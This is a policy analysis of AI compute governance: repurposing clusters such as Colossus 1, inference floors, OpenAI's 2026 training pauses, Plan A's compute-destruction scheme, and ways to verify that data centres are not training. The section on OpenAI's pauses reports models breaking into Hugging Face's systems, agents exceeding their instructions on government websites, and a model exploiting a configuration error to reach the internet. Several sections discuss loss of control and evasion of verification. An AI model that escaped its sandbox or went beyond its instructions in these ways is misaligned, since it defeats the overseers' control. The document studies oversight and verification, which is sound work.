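A popular explanation of the lease is that Colossus 1 was never much good for training. If so, handing it to customers would have sacrificed little training capacity, and taking it back would restore little. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* makes the stronger claim in its headline that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok". The article relies on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which put the cluster at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run that spans all of them, the faster chips finish each step early and wait for the slower ones. Separate copies of a model serving customers don't have to wait for each other.

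Mixing chip types can slow training because faster chips have to wait for slower ones, but this doesn't make Colossus 1 unusable for training. The cluster opened with 100,000 chips of the H100 generation, and xAI added other types as it expanded. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had used the cluster, which by then had 200,000 GPUs, for reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training.

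Even the present mixture of chips should be workable for training. H100s and H200s have the same arithmetic speed and differ in their memory, so they should keep pace with one another in most training work. By Mirae Asset's figures, they make up about 200,000 of the 220,000 chips. An operator could leave the GB200s out of a run, use them for a separate job, or give them a larger share of each step.

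The other evidence against Colossus 1 is a report that xAI achieved only 11% utilisation. Tom's Hardware applies this figure to the cluster, but The Information, which heard it from someone who had seen it in an internal memo, gives it for all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. Nobody appears to have published a figure for Colossus 1 alone. Tom's Hardware attributes the low utilisation to the cluster's mixture of chips, while Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* attributes it to immature networking and software at xAI. The Information says low utilisation in the industry is partly due to training research, because chips sit idle while researchers study one result and decide what to try next.

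Colossus 1's mixed chips probably made it less convenient for the largest training runs, and the newer, more uniform Colossus 2 suited those runs better. That is a good business reason to rent out the older site. But Colossus 1 can still train large models, and the 11% figure may reflect how xAI ran its fleet more than what another company could get from the same chips.

### How long a return to training would take

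The return time is the time a commercial fleet would need to go back to training and complete a run of a given size. The computing part of it is simple to estimate:

days = total FLOP of the run / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Colossus 1 would perform about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day if its 220,000 GPUs ran at 35% utilisation, and about 2.1 × 10^24 at 11%. These estimates treat every GPU as an H100 with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, which is slightly conservative because the GB200s are faster. The 35% figure is reasonable for a competent developer. Wccftech gives 35 to 45% as typical, with Meta at 43% and Google at 46%, while a researcher at a competitor of xAI told The Information that most companies found it hard to exceed 40%.

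| Training run | FLOP | Whole cluster at 35% | Whole cluster at 11% | A tenth of the cluster at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 4 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 76 days | 240 days | 2 years |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |

The last row shows how much compute a frontier run would have used in mid-2026 if training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4. Colossus 1 would need about a year for such a run, so taking the cluster away from a developer holds back work at the frontier. But it offers almost no protection against models up to the size of GPT-4, because a tenth of the chips could repeat GPT-4's training run in a month while the rest served customers. With today's more efficient methods, the same compute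 would produce a far better model than GPT-4.

These figures leave out many factors, most of which would lengthen the return to training. A developer needs prepared training data and staff who know how to run a large job. It tests methods on smaller runs before the main one, and may have to abandon a run and start again. Chips fail, and a cluster that has been serving customers may need new software and weeks of testing before it trains reliably. A company that never stopped doing research would have most of this ready, unlike a hosting firm that had only ever rented out machines.

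However, the table overstates training time for developers that do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek and some others now do. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though these developers don't get the full doubling in practice.

Getting hardware back from a customer can take longer than training a model on it. If SpaceX wanted Colossus 1 back for a run the size of Grok 4, it would have to give 90 days' notice, and the training would take only 76 days. At present, SpaceX would also have to wait until early 2027 to give notice. The contract wouldn't delay a run by Anthropic, which already has the machines. A company that reassigns its own chips also wouldn't have to wait, unless it has promised the capacity to customers.

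The owner or tenant would also give up revenue. Mirae Asset estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year in rent. The price in SpaceX's May filing, spread evenly over 325,000 GPUs, implies about $10 billion a year for Colossus 1's 220,000, though this is probably too high for the older chips. Using the whole cluster for 76 days would cost about $1 billion to $2.1 billion in lost rent, and a three-day run would cost about $40 million to $85 million. A frontier developer that spends billions on compute every quarter could afford either. Commercial demand gives a company a reason to keep its chips in service, but it would do little to stop the company from diverting them to train a new model that it believes would earn more.

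### Altering the machines

An operator or government could lengthen the return time by changing the hardware. The interconnect is the most practical target because training depends on it much more than text inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it promising to divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough for customers' text but too slow for the weight changes exchanged in a large training run. This would probably need only minor modifications to existing technology, along with physical access to the site and continued monitoring.

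Splitting the cluster into groups of 128 H100s would greatly slow pre-training. At 35% utilisation, each group would perform about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP a day, so it would take almost nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 14 years to match GPT-4's training compute. If each group's outside link carried half a megabyte a second, training one model across several groups by ordinary methods would also be impractical, because sending one set of weight changes for a 100-billion-weight model would take more than four days.

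Newer methods of distributed training weaken this barrier. Each group of chips trains by itself for several hundred steps, then sends a compressed summary. If a group could compress its 200 gigabytes a hundredfold, sending the result would take a little over an hour, about as long as 128 chips would need for 300 training steps of a million tokens each. Training would become less efficient as more groups joined, and no developer is known to have built a frontier-sized model over links this slow. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats distributed training as a serious problem and suggests that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

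Slow links between groups would make it harder to train a new large model, but would hardly hinder smaller jobs such as modifying an existing one. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take one group about 23 minutes. Reinforcement learning would be harder than on an open cluster, because each group needs fresh copies of the weights, but the groups could still generate attempts and send them out as text.

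This limit would have several drawbacks for the commercial user. A service that produces text could run much as before, but one that produces video would exceed the limit. A service that spreads a very large model over more than 128 chips, or moves customers' conversations between groups, might also exceed it. Updating the model would be awkward because one terabyte of weights would take 23 days to arrive at half a megabyte a second. Somebody would have to open the link under supervision or deliver the weights on a disk. The same delay would make the weights harder to steal. The owner could no longer rent the cluster to customers who want to train models, and might get less for it on resale.

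How long the barrier would last depends on what happens to the removed cables and switches. An owner who has stored them can put them back, though there appears to be no public test of how long that would take in a cluster of this size. It should take less than the 122 days xAI needed to bring its first cluster online, starting from an empty factory shell. If the owner must buy new equipment, the delay depends on whether suppliers will sell it. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could enforce the same separation electronically, but nobody has yet built one that governments would trust for this.

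Replacing the chips would create a stronger barrier but cost much more. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, 220,000 would cost nearly $7 billion. Swapping H100s for H20s would multiply the return time by almost seven, but the operator could still complete a GPT-4-sized training run within three weeks. Groq-type chips would make training far harder, but the operator would need a great many to hold a large model and would have to adapt its software. Chips with one model's weights built into their circuits would be the hardest to misuse for training but also the riskiest purchase, because the operator would have to buy new chips to upgrade to a better model or correct a dangerous flaw in the weights.

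Replacement also leaves the operator with 220,000 working H100s. The operator would have to store them under guard or shred them, since their resale value comes partly from their ability to train models.

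## What happens to AI research when compute must serve customers

The hardware in most commercial data centres can be used for training again. Whether AI research slows when compute is moved to serving customers therefore depends on the rules that keep it in that use and on what companies do with their other machines.

### A floor for customers and a floor for safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed such rules for US companies. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The proposal starts with a simple measure, followed by others that need more preparation.

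A simple measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it with an inference floor of 100%, which would allow companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers. A company with too few customers to use all its chips would have to leave the rest idle. AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

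The next measure would let some training resume. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. The remaining 5% would have to cover all its work on new capabilities, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that assist its researchers. The government would test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages based on how fast capabilities were rising.

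A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects contain some of each. AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the work they do with the compute reserved for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the research, and its competitors would get the results. Auditors could approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

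The publication rule may also lead companies to keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rule works.

AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The two floors together would then have the same effect as a 90% inference floor. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing. Cutting that share to 10% would make training runs 6.6 times smaller if they shrank in proportion. On Ho and colleagues' figures, that would set the frontier back about seven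 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

Even a 5% share allows a good deal of training. In xAI's fleet of roughly 500,000 GPUs, that share would be 25,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in 27 days, but would need almost two years to repeat Grok 4's. The floor would hold back new frontier models but leave plenty of compute to train smaller ones or modify existing ones.

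AI Futures Project thinks a fixed percentage would slow progress mostly at fairly low capability levels. It would rather have the delay later, when AI systems are more capable and a takeover is more likely. It thinks a cap on the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors, would work better if governments could run it competently. Early delay may be more useful against misuse, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon could well arrive long before one that can take over. Extra time before such a model arrives would help people prepare defences.

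### Research that a floor would not stop

AI Futures Project acknowledges two main weaknesses in the 100% floor. Companies could generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and human researchers could go on making inference more efficient. More efficient inference would also help training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A company that learned to serve customers with half the chips could also generate a model's attempts at problems with less compute once training resumed.

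Compute that serves customers can also produce training data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that forms part of a company's own training programme. The chips do the same computation in both cases, and only the use of the output differs. A developer could sell inference to an outside firm, which would have the model attempt thousands of problems, keep the best answers and sell them back. The developer would report all of this as commercial work. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes how a developer could use a model's output to train a better model, then use that model's output to train the next.

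Serving customers produces enough text to matter as training data. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, 100,000 chips produce about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, close to the 10 trillion a developer might use to train a 100-billion-weight model. Most customer conversations would make poor training material, but a company could select a small fraction.

To close this gap, AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or any other records of external inference. SpaceX expects programmers' use of Cursor to help improve Grok, and these bans would end that practice. They would also be harder to enforce than the floor itself, because an auditor would have to establish where a company's training data came from as well as what its chips were doing.

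The bans apply to the company providing the model, but its customers can also do AI research. A customer can use a hosted model to write the software for its own training runs, and some customers are rival developers. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in December to keep supplying its models to Grok Build (formerly Cursor). In August OpenAI had said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and the new agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The floor has no such rule for customers, so it would count all of this inference as commercial, even if some of it helped to build the next version of Grok.

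AI Futures Project thinks severe penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the floors, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies with the access of a privileged employee. Readers who commented on the proposal on its blog doubted that such access would last. They cited METR, which evaluates AI models and has had employee-level access at Anthropic. That access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit might lead to limits on training. One reader pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry.

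Another reader argued that no existing US law lets the government set compute shares, and that passing a new statute and writing the rules to carry it out would take four to six years. A third replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Anonymous comments aren't legal authority, but AI Futures Project's claim that the government could require pacing today, with almost no preparation, depends on a legal power that its proposal doesn't identify.

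### Shares and amounts

The industry has been moving towards inference even though no floor requires it. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that inference takes about two thirds of all AI compute, up from one third in 2023. This is an investor's rough figure, and it may include inference that companies run as part of training. It also covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show that any frontier developer is close to using 70% of its compute to serve customers.

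The compute used for training can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year. If the whole industry's stock had grown at that rate for three years, it would be nearly 11 times as large. Even if training's share had fallen from two thirds to one third over that period, training would use more than five times as much compute as before.

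Growth would weaken a binding floor in the same way. The table starts with Dean and Larsen's illustrative 66% of compute for research and is based on the assumption that the company's total compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year.

| Rule | Share left for capability research | Initial cut in research compute | Time until research compute returns to its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% inference floor alone | 30% | 2.2-fold | 1 year |
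| 70% and 25% floors, counting the spillover from safety research | 10% | 6.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 70% and 25% floors, with no spillover | 5% | 13-fold | 3.3 years |
| 100% inference floor | None | All | Not while the floor lasts |

With a year's warning, a company could meet the 70% floor by using all its new chips to serve customers, without taking any chips away from research. The floor would still slow the growth of research compute, because some of those new chips would otherwise have gone to research. But a government that wanted to hold research compute down would have to keep raising the percentage, as the AI Futures Project proposes to do if capabilities rise too fast, or limit the absolute amount.

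A mandatory floor on commercial compute constrains a company when research would earn more than serving customers. A voluntary or market-driven shift lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a middle option in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what point. It would then give companies that pass this threshold incentives to move compute and staff to safety work, inference or new applications.

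Moving compute from general research to applications could speed up the development of some of the models that biosecurity experts worry about. IFP gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a useful application, and biological models can be dangerous at much smaller scales than general ones.

### Training that moves elsewhere

A floor applies to a company's whole fleet, whereas a lease affects only the machines in it. After a lease, the owner can train elsewhere, and the tenant can use the added capacity to free some of its own chips. The combined effect on the two companies' training compute is

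change = r + f − L

where L is the leased compute that the owner would otherwise have used for training, r is the extra training compute the owner gains because of the lease, and f is the compute the tenant moves from customers to training because of it. If r and f together exceed L, the lease increases training.

L was probably much less than Colossus 1's full capacity because, by Musk's account, xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2 before the lease. xAI's low reported utilisation also suggests that a shortage of chips wasn't its main problem. L may have been larger for the later extension of the deal to part of Colossus 2.

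SpaceX could make r large by spending the rent on chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the rent of $1.25 billion a month would buy about 40,000 H100-equivalents. In less than six months, it would pay for as many chips as Colossus 1 has, which is 220,000 GPUs. This estimate leaves out buildings, electricity and other running costs, and SpaceX may well spend the money on something else.

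Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how it divided its compute before and after the lease, so f is unknown. The higher usage limits for Claude Code suggest that some of the leased capacity went to customers who had wanted more. Activant Capital reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Because demand was growing so quickly, the leased machines may have freed few of the chips that were already serving customers.

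However, the lease may have spared Anthropic from taking chips from research to meet that demand, which would have the same effect on f. Anthropic did continue to develop models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model that month. Anthropic therefore still had compute for frontier work six months after the lease, but that compute may have come from other companies it rents capacity from.

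Training can also move between countries. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. A floor on commercial compute that applied only in the US could therefore delay more capable models by about a year. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a misuser who can't get what he wants from an American company may be able to download it from a Chinese one not much more than a year later.

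### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026, which gives some idea of what a company does with its compute during a pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. During a July test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

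Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, and said it would not charge customers for this. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes the company as shifting resources towards safety. Neither account reports that OpenAI gave the freed compute to customers.

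The second pause began around 20 September, and reports differ about the reason. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

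This pause went further than the first, because OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. Customers seem to have kept access to released models throughout. An inference floor would work in much the same way, allowing service to customers while restricting what the company runs for itself.

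Some of the compute went to security tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to try to break out of them. The tests found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. In this case a pause did reduce the opportunity for misuse, because OpenAI used compute to look for flaws. A 100% inference floor would not have allowed OpenAI to do this.

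The pauses show that a frontier developer can suspend some of its most important training without closing its commercial service. They are weak evidence about repurposing compute, because there is no sign that OpenAI repurposed much of it. A company that hopes to resume training within weeks has little reason to sign new customers who will expect the capacity to remain available.

OpenAI has since trained its frontier models without internet access, and it expects to need more pauses. It has also continued to expand its business. The December agreement with SpaceX gives more developers and businesses access to its Astra models.

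In a third case, Anthropic has delayed its next pre-training run from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that six weeks is substantial when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, but believes the company postponed something, because its October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how it is using the chips intended for the run in the meantime.

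### A growing stock of chips

A pause that lets companies earn money from their chips also lets them buy more, so the longer it lasts, the more compute they could return to development when it ends. Epoch AI expects the stock of compute to grow more slowly as it gets bigger, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to build the next data centres. It estimates that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its past growth continued, but that longer construction times would delay this to about 2035.

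The clearest debate about this problem concerns AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. It describes how the US and China could agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips. The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in stages, while companies continued to use AI commercially.

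Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this agreement would make its own collapse more dangerous. Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 but let the stock of compute grow about 100-fold by 2033, and by another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, about five times faster. For a stock that has grown by a factor g,

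speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ g)

If g were 100, the explosion would run 25 times faster, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If g were 10,000, it would run about 600 times faster and take less than a day. These times are very uncertain because the fivefold figure is a modelling estimate about a process nobody has observed, but more compute would presumably make such a process faster.

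Software could add to the problem, because companies would publish new algorithms but not use the ones the agreement banned. A country that broke the agreement could then adopt all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try this, and Forethought thinks the fear of being overtaken could tempt one of them to break the agreement first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage would have prevented the explosion, building up the stock of compute could create a new danger.

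### Threatening to destroy the data centres

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, on the same terms. If one country broke the agreement, the other could shut down the violator's compute.

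Forethought doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion took only days, the other country would have to detect it and respond almost immediately. The cheating country could copy its model weights and research elsewhere before losing its data centres, and it could prepare troops to defend them.

Forethought is most worried that if one country cheated, the other would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, and the same fear would stop a country from destroying a cheating country's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new industry that depended on robots to prevent the cheating country from rebuilding. A government under pressure from its own businesses might well wait, and Forethought thinks a delay of a few days could be fatal. It suggests that governments could program AI systems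 to carry out the destruction automatically, which would create dangers of its own.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism, that Plan A explains in detail how countries could destroy each other's compute but hardly explains how they would settle disputes before reaching that point. Experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation.

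Forethought's alternative is to stop building AI chips and chip factories and allow capabilities to rise slowly through better software. A country that broke the agreement would then have no large stock of new chips to exploit. The main drawback is that more capable AI might have to come from methods that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. Forethought leans towards starting this way because a government could add hardware later but would find it very hard to persuade companies to give up hardware they had already bought.

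AI Futures Project says the build-up of compute is a smaller problem for a US-only floor, because it expects such a floor to last a year or so at most. The argument over Plan A is also mainly about loss of control. But a larger stock of compute would help a government that wanted to train a model for its own attacks, even without an intelligence explosion. A fleet 100 times the size of Colossus 1 could in principle finish a Grok 4-sized training run in 18 hours, compared with 76 days on Colossus 1, though it would probably lose a lot of efficiency.

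Forethought's alternative could carry a higher risk of misuse by small groups than Plan A. A criminal group gains little from the size of a national chip stock, but a more efficient algorithm could let it do more with the few chips it has. Forethought accepts that software advances would probably leak to secret projects. It suggests better security, and algorithms that work well only on large clusters.

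Plan A tries to slow software progress, but it would also require companies to publish their research. In a discussion AI Futures Project opened about the plan, one reader feared that researchers would discover and publish a method powerful enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because he believed about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models. This ban would do more to limit misuse by small groups than the plan's rules on large data centres, but one of its authors has said the plan would still work without it.

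## Checking that a commercial data centre is not training

A rule that lets a data centre serve customers but not train new models works only if someone can tell which it is doing. Conventional training needs far more traffic between machines than serving text does, so that traffic reveals much more than a satellite photograph or a monthly electricity bill, neither of which is enough to settle the question.

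### How different the traffic is

In 2025, Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, or 30,000 racks at 100 H100-equivalents each. If the racks shared the work evenly, each would handle about 6,000 tokens a second. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the traffic per rack would be 20 to 25 kilobytes a second. The fast cables between racks can carry roughly 400 gigabytes a second, about 16 million times as much.

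This average is crude, since Google doesn't use every rack to serve text and demand varies through the day. But if only a tenth of the racks served all the text, each would still handle about 250 kilobytes a second, less than a millionth of what the cables can carry.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers with four GPUs in total. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second from one server to the other, while serving text sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They also estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Training it at one step every ten seconds would require roughly 260 gigabytes a second, while a group of 72 GPUs serving it to customers would need about 1.4 megabytes a second.

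A bandwidth limit makes use of this gap. The operator and the inspector agree on a maximum rate between servers, and monitoring software raises an alarm if traffic exceeds it, or the network equipment blocks the excess. In the experiment, a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would have kept the training runs from finishing in any reasonable time. Text, images and short videos stayed below it, although images came close at 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit. A large group of chips serving many users at once would need a higher one.

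Training and inference produce different amounts of traffic, so a traffic counter can tell them apart. But compliance with an inference floor also depends on whether the company ran the inference for customers, which the counter cannot detect.

### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an inspector could check an operator's declaration of what its chips did. The inspector must confirm that the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that the operator has no hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks that could do this: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

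All six layers are meant for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Most would not reliably reveal a small fine-tuning job. The table covers the main methods inspectors could use inside a known data centre, some of which combine several layers.

| Method | What it checks | Cost or burden | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
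| Audits and staff interviews | Whether records and employees' accounts agree | Staff time, legal protection for whistleblowers | Usable now |
| Bandwidth limits | How much data moves between machines | Mostly software and network settings | Small prototypes |
| Power and current sensors | The pattern of the chips' electricity use | A modest meter, or a sensor on each chip | Simulations and laboratory tests |
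| Network taps | What data enters and leaves a group of chips | From under 0.01% to about 1.5% of the data centre's cost | Prototypes, built partly from commercial parts |
| Re-running a sample of outputs | Whether the declared model produced them | Stored records and a small separate cluster | Demonstrated on individual models |
| Proof of memory or work | Whether declared work accounts for the machine's memory or computation | Timing devices close to the servers | Early research |
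| Memory wipes | Whether undeclared data remains on the machine | Tens of minutes out of service, or hours if disks are included | Early experiments |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which code, models and data the chip used | Possibly new chips | Some features on sale, others years away |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training run involves many engineers and technicians, which improves the odds that one of them will report it.

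Power meters could be a cheap way to detect training. Training repeats the same sequence of calculations thousands of times, so a cluster's power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that reads a whole facility's power at least twice a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test that uses the current flowing into individual GPUs. The test distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for model families not used to develop it.

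An alarm of this kind cannot prove that a cluster is doing no undeclared computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), that power readings alone set only a loose limit on how much the cluster could be doing. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

Network taps provide more detailed evidence. A tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it, in the simplest case by splitting the light in an optical fibre. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre cost to build, and that taps on the much faster internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the outside links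 and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic, but nobody has yet shown that such equipment would be secure against a hostile government.

A data centre that only runs inference for customers is cheaper to check than one that also does some permitted training. Inspectors can check inference by drawing a boundary around a few hundred chips and watching the text and files that cross it, but to check training they need a much larger boundary or taps on the expensive internal links. A complete pause on training would therefore be easier to verify than a 70% inference floor. A data centre that rents machines to customers for their own jobs would be among the hardest to check, even though all of its work is commercial.

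### Re-running a sample

An inspector who knows how much data crossed a boundary still does not know which model produced it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from August, describes a way to identify the model without taking any customer data off the site.

The taps turn each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the data behind them into a sealed room in the data centre, where separate computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If everything matches, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

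The sample can be small. If n randomly chosen outputs all pass, and the test would have caught any that broke the rules, the inspector can be 95% confident that the share breaking them is no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 3,000 outputs this is 0.1%, regardless of the fleet's size. That is useful against training on any serious scale, but much less useful against individual acts of misuse, because 0.1% of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example of a 200,000-GPU fleet is 17 million.

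Readers of the draft disagreed about how practical re-running is. One argued that getting identical results would require the operator to freeze or rebuild much of its software. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but still thought re-running training would be much harder.

False alarms may be the more serious problem. If one honest output in 1,000 failed to match, a sample of 3,000 would produce about three false alarms on average. Some checks would also use AI models to judge what customers were doing, and those judgements would often be wrong. Cankaya's system overview calls for tests to measure how often these errors happen and for an agreed procedure to separate faults from cheating, but it does not yet include that procedure.

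### Memory checks and chip features

Inspectors could also test the servers directly. In a proof of memory, a device requests a random piece of the data that the operator says a server holds. Reading it from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the delay indicates whether the server holds the data locally. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this works between servers in a real cluster. A proof of work compares the computation needed for the declared output with the computation the chips could have done in the time available.

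To wipe a machine's memory, the operator fills it with random data, and the inspector then asks for samples to confirm that nothing else is left. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their disks takes hours. A half-hour wipe once a day would take up 2% of the time available for customers, but doing so every hour would take up half.

Current prototypes of these checks might barely slow reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Stricter versions of re-running, memory proofs and wipes probably would slow it, given today's training methods, and at least some of those stricter versions now look feasible at short notice.

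Features built into the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. But rivals would still have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and there is no practical way to examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chips with weak security might need replacing.

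Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. These estimates allow for some setbacks, such as developers learning to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

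Since then, most progress has been on individual components. Engineers have built prototype taps and bandwidth limits, and researchers have published the power and current tests. There appears to be no public case of a frontier data centre running under a complete system. A government that imposed a training pause today would have to start with audits, interviews and simple traffic or power monitoring, and add the rest later.

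### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues drafted the most detailed plan for using such checks, a treaty under which companies could keep offering their existing AI services. A coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Their basic task would be to establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Where the treaty allows medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods.

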